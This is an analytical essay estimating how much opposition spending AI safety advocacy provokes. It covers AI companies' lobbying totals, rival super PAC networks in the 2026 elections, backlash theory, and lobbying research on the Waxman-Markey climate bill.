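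A former member of the center's staff, who also wanted more advocacy, accepted that advocacy has more downside than research. A failed research project usually wastes only the money, while a campaign can make the issue partisan or lock in a bad law. Neither the former staff member nor Green-Lowe estimated the probability of such harm, but Green-Lowe suggested, for the sake of argument, that a good advocate might be worth ten good researchers. If advocacy either does ten times as much good as research or does harm as large as that benefit, it is the better choice as long as the chance of harm is below 45%. If the harm would be five times as large as the benefit, the limit falls to 15%.

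### Backfire probabilities in other estimates

The Rethink Priorities model mentioned earlier, which covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk, lets users set the chance that a project does harm. In one set of figures for a project to reduce existential risk, the project has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. If a good effect is worth 100, the expected value is

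0.027 × (0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 30) = 1.65.

The value would be 1.89 without the chance of harm, so backfire reduces it by about 13%. The reduction is much greater for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and the estimates are negative under most such weightings.

The 13% is close to Neyman's 10%, but Neyman built his figure from what a particular opponent might do, so anyone can replace his $2 million with a better number. Rethink Priorities' settings are the chance and size of a bad effect, with no account of who would cause it or how, so it is hard to use evidence about lobbying or super PACs to adjust them.

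A reader of Rethink Priorities' model announcement noticed that a very large AI project and a small one had the same chance of backfiring if they failed. The reader expected the large project to be more likely both to succeed and to do harm. A fixed chance of harm would likewise overstate the value of a large advocacy campaign.

*Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* argues that projects within the same field also differ dramatically in their risk of causing harm. By that reasoning, lobbying for cage-free farming laws needs its own risk figure, separate from the one for the rest of animal welfare. The global health estimates described earlier, including the one for Mongolia's tobacco tax, don't give individual projects their own risk figures.

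## AI lobbying and super PAC spending since 2023

Leading the Future and its affiliates, a network little more than a year old, spent about $38 million on the 2026 congressional elections. AI companies' federal lobbying has also grown quickly since 2023, but much of it concerns subjects other than AI safety laws, and some of the growth comes from Anthropic, which has promoted such laws. Adding all this money together would greatly overstate the opposition to these laws.

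### What five companies spent on lobbying

The table shows federal lobbying in millions of dollars. Dashes mark gaps in the series.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | 24.3 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 (April–June only) | – |
| Anthropic | 0.2 | at most 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 | – |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | – |
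| Andreessen Horowitz | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 (Jan–Sept only) | – | – |

The 2025 figures for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Meta's 2024 figure is calculated from the 8% rise that Issue One reports for 2025, and Nvidia's 2023 figure is calculated from a running total that begins in December 2022. Ithildin, an unofficial compilation of filings, lists OpenAI's spending by quarter, and the quarterly amounts add up to Issue One's figures.

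Anthropic's early spending is less certain. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that the company spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023 and just over $5.1 million in total since it began lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts its 2025 spending at $3.1 million, which leaves at most $1.8 million for 2024. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $1.49 million in 2025 as of August, according to The American Bazaar, which should cover the first two quarterly reports. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) adds $1.3 million for the third quarter.

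Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together increased their lobbying spending from about $1.1 million in 2023 to $11 million in 2025. This tenfold rise may not show an industry mobilising, because all three started from almost nothing. Meta spends nearly twice as much as the other four companies combined, but its spending rose only 8% in 2025, while all federal lobbying grew 15.9%, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. In the first nine months of 2026, Meta spent about $19.0 million, slightly less than the $19.7 million that Issue One (2025) found for the same months a year earlier.

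Lobbying totals for the latest quarter, July to September, vary considerably with the method of counting. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian-language report, says that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a record and together spent nearly $6 million. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the three companies' total at about $7.5 million.

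The larger figure probably includes fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately. Project On Government Oversight calls $7.5 million a 23% rise on the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for April to June. The companies' own reports for those months total only $4.4 million, based on the figures in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). A company's own report is meant to include what it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports counts that money twice. LegiList avoids this by using whichever of the two figures is larger. Ithildin adds them, which gives $6.95 million for OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 instead of $5.01 million.

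### What the companies lobby about

A lobbying report gives one total for the quarter and doesn't divide it by subject. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June puts the total at $1.97 million, which covers AI standards and oversight as well as export controls, military procurement, health care, energy, employment and children's online safety. For most of the bills it lists, the report gives only a phrase such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", so a reader can't tell whether the company supported or opposed them.

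Other events explain some of the growth at least as well as safety laws do. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, while it was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models. Anthropic's lobbying report listed the subjects of that dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline.

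Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025, during a dispute over selling advanced chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites an estimate that restrictions on those sales had cost the company $50 billion. Nvidia's lobbying reports name particular chip bills, which Pritchard (2026) tried to identify in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*. OpenAI reports lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Andreessen Horowitz, which also invests in cryptocurrency, reports lobbying on digital assets and tax as well as AI.

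These differences matter for interpreting the tenfold rise. Nvidia accounts for about 44% of the $10 million increase between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic for 29% and OpenAI for 27%. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* names Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as opponents of state AI regulation, but not Nvidia or Anthropic. OpenAI's share of the increase is $2.7 million, part of which went on lobbying about copyright and cloud computing. Nvidia may also have lobbied against safety rules, but the increase in its total spending is poor evidence that it did.

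The number of lobbyists is no better as a measure. Six large companies, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and 324 in the second, according to Issue One. Alphabet, Google's parent company, went from 88 lobbyists to 111, an increase of 23, while the total for the six companies rose by only 17. Thirty-one of the 324 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

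### The $130 million total for 2025

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the most comprehensive figure for AI lobbying, almost $130 million in 2025. Spending in the last quarter was 38% higher than a year earlier. The total since the start of 2023 is nearly $300 million.

Bloomberg Government searched the reports of outside lobbying firms for keywords and added up the fees from every report that matched. This overstates AI lobbying because the keywords include "robotics", "big data", "smart glasses" and "self-driving", and because it counts a firm's whole fee even if the firm lobbied on AI and five other subjects. It also understates AI lobbying because it leaves out the reports that companies file for their own staff, so most of Meta's $26 million is probably missing.

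The $130 million also includes money spent lobbying against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million, and the songwriters' society ASCAP spent more on lobbyists than Anthropic or Apple did. Both groups want to stop AI companies from using copyrighted music without permission.

Bloomberg Government's analysis isolates AI-related spending reasonably well for one opponent of state regulation, Andreessen Horowitz. The firm paid outside lobbyists $1 million for AI-related work, more than triple its 2024 figure. Its lobbying spending as a whole rose less steeply, which suggests that it shifted its attention towards AI.

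Two other totals have been published for 2025. Issue One's $71 million covers all lobbying spending by eight technology companies, including Microsoft and TikTok's parent company but not Anthropic. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a figure of $109 million for the technology industry. The three totals overlap, so adding them would count some spending more than once, and none of them measures opposition to AI safety laws.

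### Leading the Future and other opponents

Election spending is easier to classify because most large committees have declared a position on regulation. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from Molly White's tracker, describes a network of four super PACs. Leading the Future collects most of the money and passes it on. Think Big supports Democrats, American Mission supports Republicans, and Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October 2026, supports candidates who favour data centres.

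Nearly all the money comes from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI maintain that it is staying out of the midterms.

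The sums attached to the network vary by a factor of almost four, mainly because they describe different stages:

- At its launch the network had a war chest of about $100 million. In February 2026 it planned to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).
- By April it announced that it had raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported.
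- Citation Needed's count of the public filings shows $80.8 million raised.
- The same count shows $37.6 million spent for or against candidates, in 50 races.

Even the $80.8 million may be slightly too high. The donors that Citation Needed names gave about $76 million. The remaining $5 million appears under Think Big, which received a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future in early 2026, so the tracker may have counted that money twice.

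The network finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That leaves roughly $20 million that the network neither kept nor spent directly on congressional candidates. Of this, $3 million went to a state committee, American Mission Florida, in early 2026. Staff, polling and grants to the network's nonprofit could account for much of the rest.

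Of the $37.6 million, the network spent $8.2 million attacking one candidate, Bores. The other 78% supported candidates, with half of the total going to Republicans. Stan, citing WIRED, puts its general election spending at about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Supporting a candidate who was going to win anyway can still buy goodwill, but it is a different kind of opposition from attacking the sponsor of a safety law.

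Three other sources of opposition money are much harder to measure. Build American AI is the network's nonprofit arm, and its $10 million advertising campaign only partly indicates its size. Innovation Council Action, also a nonprofit, is backed by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. It planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda before deciding whom to help. Meta's own committees concentrate on state elections, so a count of spending on congressional races leaves them out.

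Some large donations by the same donors should be counted separately. Andreessen Horowitz has put $47.5 million into Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. The firm and its founders also gave $12 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, and the Brockmans gave it $25 million. The gifts to MAGA Inc. may have bought some influence over AI policy, but the donors had many other reasons to want the president's favour. Including all of these donations would more than double the network's total.

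### The groups that support regulation

Public First Action, a nonprofit, is at the centre of the main network on the other side. It has one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Anthropic followed its first $20 million gift with another $20 million in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of the super PACs, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

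Public First Action had announced $80 million by the end of June, of which $20 million had arrived within ten days. Anthropic's second gift would bring the total to at least $100 million, less than the $140 million Leading the Future announced but more than its filings show.

Most of the safety groups' money was in the nonprofit, which passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter alone. Its super PACs together held only about $2 million at midyear, while Leading the Future held $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Axios concluded that the safety groups were far behind in fundraising, but the super PAC balances exclude the nonprofit's money.

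Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC founded by Democratic organisers and backed by technology workers, also supports strict safety rules. It had nearly $400,000 at midyear, too little to affect any of the totals.

White's tracker counts $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. This total includes both supporters and opponents of regulation, though news reports often use it as the size of the industry's campaign. Subtracting Leading the Future's $37.6 million leaves about $41 million, most of which should be Public First's, since Stan says the money came from two networks. The two counts may date from slightly different days, but on these figures the supporters of regulation spent at least as much as their opponents on congressional races.

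| Network | Amount it announced | Amount in public filings | Spent on congressional races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | over $140 million | $76–81 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First | over $80 million by June | mostly undisclosed | up to about $41 million |

Transformer (2026) counted filings up to April 10 and found that the side favouring light regulation had spent $8.15 million and the safety side $3.56 million. The gap later narrowed, largely because of spending on Bores's race. Estimates of the spending in his favour range from $10 million to $19 million, depending on which groups they include.

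### What the public record leaves out

The disclosure rules have gaps on both sides. Transformer calculated that by April at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs from donors whom outsiders could not identify. Anthropic made its first gift on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, so other donors must have supplied the election money. The condition may make little difference, since Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work and free the remaining donations for elections.

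Leading the Future is the more open of the two about its donors. Its super PACs name them, although one $100,000 gift linked to the AI company Perplexity came through a separate entity. Perplexity is a government contractor and could not legally donate.

Lobbying reports also omit a good deal of spending. Companies pay consultants and public relations firms for advice that doesn't legally count as lobbying. TurbineOne, a defence company, told Bloomberg Government that it uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for its messaging on AI, but Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for it, so the fees aren't disclosed. State lobbying falls under separate rules, so a company could have spent heavily to fight RAISE and SB 53 without increasing its federal total.

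### A better indicator of opposition

An analyst trying to detect backlash should count only spending against regulation, and should compare it with the size of the industry. If opposition spending grows faster than revenue, something besides the industry's ordinary growth is pushing it up, and a reaction to safety laws is one candidate. The indicator is

opposition share = spending against AI regulation ÷ the AI industry's revenue.

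A narrow count includes only Leading the Future's $37.6 million. A broad count adds the roughly $29.5 million that Meta and OpenAI spent on federal lobbying, on all subjects, from July 2025 to June 2026, for a total of about $67 million.

AI industry revenue is harder to total, because many AI companies are private and others don't report AI revenue separately. But one company's revenue is enough to set a rough ceiling on the share spent on lobbying and super PACs. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The narrow count of spending equals 0.22% of that quarter's revenue, and the broad count 0.40%. The whole industry's revenue over the full period was much larger, so the true share of disclosed spending is smaller. Even measured against this one quarter, undisclosed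 spending would have to exceed $100 million to bring the broad count up to 1%.

Opponents could therefore afford to spend many times more than they have. But for the backlash term, the change in the share of revenue they spend matters more than its level, and a single quarter of revenue isn't enough to measure that change. Revenue is also an imperfect benchmark for some opponents. Andreessen Horowitz profits when the companies it owns become more valuable, which can happen years before they earn much, and most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising.

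Total federal lobbying spending is a cruder denominator, but it is available for every year. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz accounted for about 0.61% of it in 2024 and at least 0.60% in 2025, a figure that omits Andreessen Horowitz's last quarter. By this measure, the three opponents of state regulation barely increased their share of lobbying. But Meta spends so much that changes in the other two companies' spending barely affect the combined share. OpenAI's share rose by almost half, from 0.038% to 0.056%. Meta could also have moved lobbyists from privacy to AI without spending more.

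Election spending grew much faster than any of this. A network that did not exist in mid-2025 had spent more by November 2026 than Meta spends on federal lobbying in a year. Building the Future spent about $2.5 million of that on the issue of data centres, and the network's other committees spent the remaining $35 million. If safety laws have provoked large new spending, it is most likely in that $35 million and in spending by state committees and nonprofits that the federal totals miss.

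## How much opposition spending was caused by safety wins

An estimate should subtract only the opposition that safety advocates provoked, so an analyst has to judge how much they provoked. For Leading the Future, this means guessing what a handful of donors would have done without SB 1047 or RAISE. The analyst can use research on earlier policies to judge whether such a reaction was likely, and look for some evidence that it happened in the committee's own history.

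### When new policies provoke organised opponents

*Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (Patashnik, 2022) defines a policy backlash as widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted policy change. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, later expanded the theory into a book. According to *Countermobilization* (SoRelle, 2025), a review of that book, a lasting backlash requires opponents to have a motive, the means to organise and an opportunity to act.

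A policy can motivate opposition by concentrating its burden on one group, threatening the standing of people attached to existing arrangements, benefiting people whom others consider undeserving, or going further than voters want.

RAISE's costs fall on a few very large developers and are small next to what opponents have spent. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, while Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores, one of the law's sponsors. The costs also don't explain why the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, because most of the startups their firm funds are presumably too small for the law's heaviest duties. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised Governor Hochul for bringing the final version into line with California's law, but the committee went on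 attacking Bores. Its donors were probably worried more about stricter laws that might follow than about RAISE itself.

A threat to valued arrangements fits these donors better as an explanation. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that technology startups had stayed out of politics throughout both men's careers, and that bad government policy was now the greatest threat to startups. *Politics and the Future*, a statement from their firm, a16z, warns that misguided regulation can kill an industry and gives nuclear power as the example. People who believe this will see danger in even a mild safety law. The statement also accuses large technology companies of wanting regulation that protects their monopolies, which is a version of the complaint about undeserving beneficiaries.

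There is less sign of overreach. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reports that a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found strong support for safety rules in both parties. A popular revolt against frontier laws therefore looks unlikely. The theory points instead to a reaction led by a few wealthy people, who have the means to organise whenever they like. They also have many opportunities to do so, because American opponents who lose in one place can try another legislature, an election or Congress.

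The frequency of such reactions is harder to establish. Patashnik counted 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy between 1960 and 2019 that used the word "backlash". The highest counts were in 1964 (171), 1966 (131), 2017 (102), 2016 (98) and 2019 (67). In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, but by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade, immigration and other subjects. The great majority described conservative reactions. Patashnik attributes the spread to partisan polarisation, cultural change and the federal government's involvement in many more areas of life.

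This count can't show how likely a particular law is to provoke a backlash, because that depends on how many comparable laws passed without one, which newspapers seldom report. The count also depends on how readily journalists used the word "backlash", and it misses opposition that lobbying firms carry out privately. Patashnik's book examines some policies that provoked no backlash, including the bailout of savings and loan associations, but a few case studies aren't enough to estimate how often backlash occurs.

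SoRelle objects instead that the definition is so broad that it may include ordinary politics. Companies facing a new cost usually lobby against it, and SoRelle suggests keeping "backlash" for groups that feel a loss of status. The label matters less for a cost-effectiveness estimate, because routine lobbying against a bill is still induced opposition if the companies would not have done it without the bill.

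### From SB 1047 to Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz was involved in elections before any legislature had passed a frontier AI bill. In *Politics and the Future*, it announced that it would support candidates "for the first time", based on their attitude to technology in general. By July 2024, its founders described the firm's political efforts as under way. California's legislature passed SB 1047 later that summer.

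Andreessen Horowitz "masterminded" the campaign against SB 1047, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, and the investor Ron Conway took part. Transformer isn't neutral, as its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute. But Andreessen Horowitz and Conway both later backed Leading the Future, so some of the bill's opponents did help to found the committee.

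After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, the debate shifted to whether states should regulate AI at all. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, reports that Lehane was at the White House in March 2025 discussing a list of OpenAI's priorities, which included overriding state AI laws. Transformer, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Lehane also joined early conversations that year about shaping industry-friendly policies.

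New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025. In July the US Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and immigration bill. The House had passed the moratorium, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported it. Leading the Future launched on August 25, less than two months after the Senate vote. Meta announced a super PAC for California elections the next day and another for state elections across the country in September.

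When the committee launched, no state had enacted a frontier safety law. SB 1047 had been vetoed, Hochul had not yet decided on RAISE, and SB 53 was still before California's legislature. The committee's first $100 million therefore cannot have been a response to the passage of such a law, though it may well have been a response to attempts to pass one. Any harm from that money belongs mainly in *a*, the cost of attempting.

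The closest thing to a win was the defeat of the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, helped coordinate the opposition to it. In The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025), Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called the new committee a "Hail Mary pass" by an industry that had just lost in Congress. If he was right, blocking the moratorium provoked some of the spending. But the moratorium would have covered all kinds of state AI laws, so the two sides were fighting over more than frontier bills.

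### What the founders said and whom they attacked

The committee's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, told The Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Vlasto told The Washington Post that this camp had spent a decade building think tanks and policy organisations. A person familiar with the plans said the committee would concentrate on states whose laws slowed AI development or matched the views of "doomers", people who think AI could threaten human survival.

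These statements are good evidence that the founders were thinking about safety advocates, but weaker evidence about any particular bill, since Vlasto was complaining about a movement that had existed for years. The launch announcement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), mentions no safety bill and is mainly about economic growth, national security and China. It lists New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the four states where the committee would start work. By September 2026 the first three had frontier laws, but they are also large states with many seats in Congress, so they would have been sensible places to start anyway.

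Bores was the clearest target. The committee named him almost a year before the midterms, and he told Lapowsky that it did so publicly mainly to scare other legislators. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on this race. Yet the committee did not campaign against Micah Lasher, another co-sponsor of RAISE, who beat Bores. It may simply have seen no point in attacking both leading candidates, but its choice shows that sponsoring the law was not enough to make someone a target.

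Most of the other spending has no visible connection to a safety law. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican committee spent about $372,000 on a Texas advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. The network also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which WYSU (2026) described as a hotspot in the fight over state AI regulation. Supporting a governor who might veto AI bills could plausibly prevent safety laws, but it would also protect the industry from any other AI law.

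### Other reasons for the money

The cryptocurrency industry had shown that this kind of spending worked. Its super PAC, Fairshake, and affiliated groups spent about $135 million in the 2024 elections, helping friendly candidates in both parties and attacking critics, often with advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Fairshake got the result it wanted in almost all of its races. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of cryptocurrency, lost his seat, and Katie Porter lost a Senate primary in California after Fairshake spent $10 million against her. The following year, Congress passed a law that the industry wanted.

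Leading the Future copied this model and involved some of the same people and donors. Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman, Lehane had helped set Fairshake up, and Andreessen Horowitz had been one of its largest donors. Fairshake's success therefore explains the new committee's form and much of its timing, but explains less well why the donors thought AI needed one. The Washington Post observed that AI companies had not faced the regulatory obstacles that once held back cryptocurrency firms, so their donors were probably acting on fear of future obstacles.

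The AI industry had many state measures to fear besides catastrophic-risk bills. Jenkins cites one count of nearly 1,100 state AI bills in 2025 and another of 163 state laws that touched on AI. Most states had restricted election deepfakes, intimate deepfakes or both, and Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) connects the industry's spending with this growing patchwork of state laws rather than with any one law. A company could want uniform federal rules instead, even if no legislator had proposed a frontier law.

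Meta may have been more worried about new child-safety laws than about frontier AI laws when it launched its California committee. That month, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, senators were investigating the company over internal rules that had let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.

The committee was also concerned about data centres from the beginning. The person who described its plans to The Washington Post said it would target counties that restricted AI infrastructure. The issue grew much larger in 2026, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November, according to Stan. Local anger about data centres could have kept the committee funded even if safety advocates had given up.

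The change of administration gave opponents of state AI laws allies in the White House and a realistic chance of overriding those laws, which made their spending more likely to succeed. President Trump's adviser David Sacks was a critic of "doomers", and Leading the Future's positions mostly matched his. Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Trump in July 2024, citing taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. Their chief complaint was a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, according to Fortune (2024), but AI policy was one of their reasons, so safety advocates may have contributed to the endorsement too.

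The growth of AI companies contributed to opposition spending mainly by giving people the means to donate. That helps explain a larger lobbying budget, but it doesn't explain why donors who were already rich in 2023 waited until 2025 to set up a committee for AI.

### Ways to estimate the induced share

An analyst can compare opposition spending before and after a bill passes or a governor signs it. If spending rises well above its earlier trend, the excess is an estimate of how much the event caused. The method works best when events are far apart and opponents have no warning of them. In this case, New York's vote on RAISE, the defeat of the moratorium and the launch of the committee all happened within about three months, and donors who expected state laws could have acted before any legislature voted.

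The date of a donation can also be a misleading guide to what prompted it. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave Leading the Future $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, just after Hochul signed RAISE. Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, could not tell whether the money was new or part of an earlier pledge. The announced totals suggest that some of it had been pledged earlier. Lapowsky says the committee raised $125 million in 2025, and Axios reported a total of more than $140 million by April 2026. The total therefore rose by only about $15 million, although filings show that the committee received $25 million in that period.

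Comparison with other industries avoids the problem of dates. It estimates what AI companies would have spent anyway from the spending of an industry that faces no AI safety movement. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* gives figures for the 2026 elections up to the end of March. Leading the Future had raised $75.1 million, while Win for America, a super PAC for online betting companies that also followed Fairshake's example, had raised $43 million. If AI donors would have given $43 million without any safety campaigns, those campaigns induced the remaining $32 million, or 43% of Leading the Future's total.

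The estimate of how much opposition spending safety wins caused depends almost entirely on which industry is used for comparison. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, had raised $135 million for 2026. By that standard, AI donors gave less than expected, and the share of their spending caused by safety wins is zero. Neither industry is a clean comparison, because both differ in size from the AI industry and both face regulation, so their totals include spending in reaction to laws they dislike.

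The remaining approach is to classify spending by its stated motive or its target. If the attack on Bores is the only spending that safety laws caused, the share is $8.2 million of the $37.6 million that the network spent on congressional races, or 22%. This figure is the easiest to calculate, but it could be far too low, because donors may have funded friendly candidates in safe seats to gain votes against future safety laws. The figure could also be too high if the committee would have attacked another critic of the industry without RAISE.

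Public statements don't settle how much of the spending was caused by safety wins, because political committees choose their words for effect. "A patchwork of regulation" is probably a more appealing complaint than the cost of any particular rule. It's also unclear whose motives to consider. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it did not direct Leading the Future, but OpenAI's president is one of the committee's largest donors and Lehane reportedly advises it informally.

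These methods give estimates from zero to 43%, though nearly all the money may have been a reaction to the safety movement in general. For frontier safety bills alone, a share between a quarter and a half seems easier to defend than three-quarters. Three-quarters would be plausible only if Fairshake's success, the other thousand or so state bills and a friendly administration had very little effect on the donors.

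### From the network's total to one campaign's share

The table shows three possible shares of the $140 million that the network said it had raised by April 2026, and of the $75 million in public filings for the same period.

| Induced share | Of the announced $140 million | Of the $75 million in filings |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $35 million | $19 million |
| 50% | $70 million | $38 million |
| 75% | $105 million | $56 million |

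Using announced rather than filed money changes the estimate almost as much as using a 50% rather than a 25% share. Neither column includes Meta's committees for state elections, which Public Citizen puts at $65 million. Applying the same shares to Meta would add $16 million to $49 million, although child-safety laws may account for much of that.

Even the correct row of the table would give only the opposition spending that all safety advocates caused together, but a donor needs to know how much one campaign added. Suppose advocates caused 50% of the spending, or $50 million of the $100 million announced at the launch and $20 million of the $40 million that followed. If ten equally alarming campaigns came before the launch, dividing the $50 million among them gives $5 million each.

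The later $20 million could be a reaction to SB 53 and RAISE, the two frontier laws that governors signed between the launch and April 2026. Each law would then have caused $10 million of the spending. A campaign that raised the chance of one of these laws by five percentage points would be responsible for 5% of that, or $500,000, bringing its total to $5.5 million, about 4% of the $140 million. These figures still measure spending rather than harm.

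Founding a committee is closer to an all-or-nothing decision than equal division assumes. If SB 1047 alone had alarmed the donors enough to start one, the campaign for RAISE added nothing to the founding money. If they acted only because bills kept returning after each defeat, stopping any one campaign might have prevented the whole $50 million. An analyst who can't tell which case is true can multiply the $50 million by the probability that a campaign was necessary for the founding. A 2% chance makes that campaign responsible for an expected $1 million.

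Someone deciding whether to fund a new campaign faces a different calculation, because the committee already exists. Its website described the goal as "enduring infrastructure" rather than short-term wins alone, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and it still had money left after the 2026 elections. A new bill can't have caused the committee's founding, but it can lead donors to give more, or lead the committee to spend money it would otherwise have held back or used on data centres. If a bill prompts an extra $10 million of donations, the estimated cost of the campaign for it should include the campaign's share of that $10 million and none of the original $140 million.

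## What opposition spending does to a rule's chance of survival

An estimate of induced spending is useful only if an analyst can convert it into a change in the chance that a rule survives. The earlier invented example assumed that backlash raised the chance of reversal by 20 percentage points. No published study appears to have measured how much opponents of an AI law would have to spend to have that effect. The closest evidence comes from research on American lobbying and elections, including a study of a climate bill that estimates both the amount spent on lobbying and the change in the bill's chances.

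### How lobbying affected the Waxman-Markey climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it in the summer of 2009, but its supporters fell a few votes short in the Senate and withdrew it a year later. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimated how lobbying affected the bill's chances. According to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

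Meng and Rode first had to work out which companies wanted the bill to pass. Companies' statements may be unreliable, so the researchers used share prices and a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen. The price of a bet on the bill showed how likely traders thought it was to pass. When that price rose, shares in companies that would gain from the bill should have risen too, and shares in companies that would lose should have fallen.

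The size of the share price movement shows how much a company had at stake. If news raises the bill's chances by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fall 0.5% as a result, going from no chance of passage to certainty would cost the company about 5% of its value.

Meng and Rode compared these estimates with what each company spent on lobbying. Companies with more at stake spent more, whether they expected to gain or lose. General Electric was among the biggest spenders that stood to gain, while the expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*).

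The relationship between stakes and spending differed between companies that expected to gain from the bill and those that expected to lose. The researchers interpreted this difference using a game-theoretic model in which each company lobbies for its own benefit. In the model, lobbying by the expected losers had more effect. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* notes that the expected winners spent more in total, but lobbying overall still cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%.

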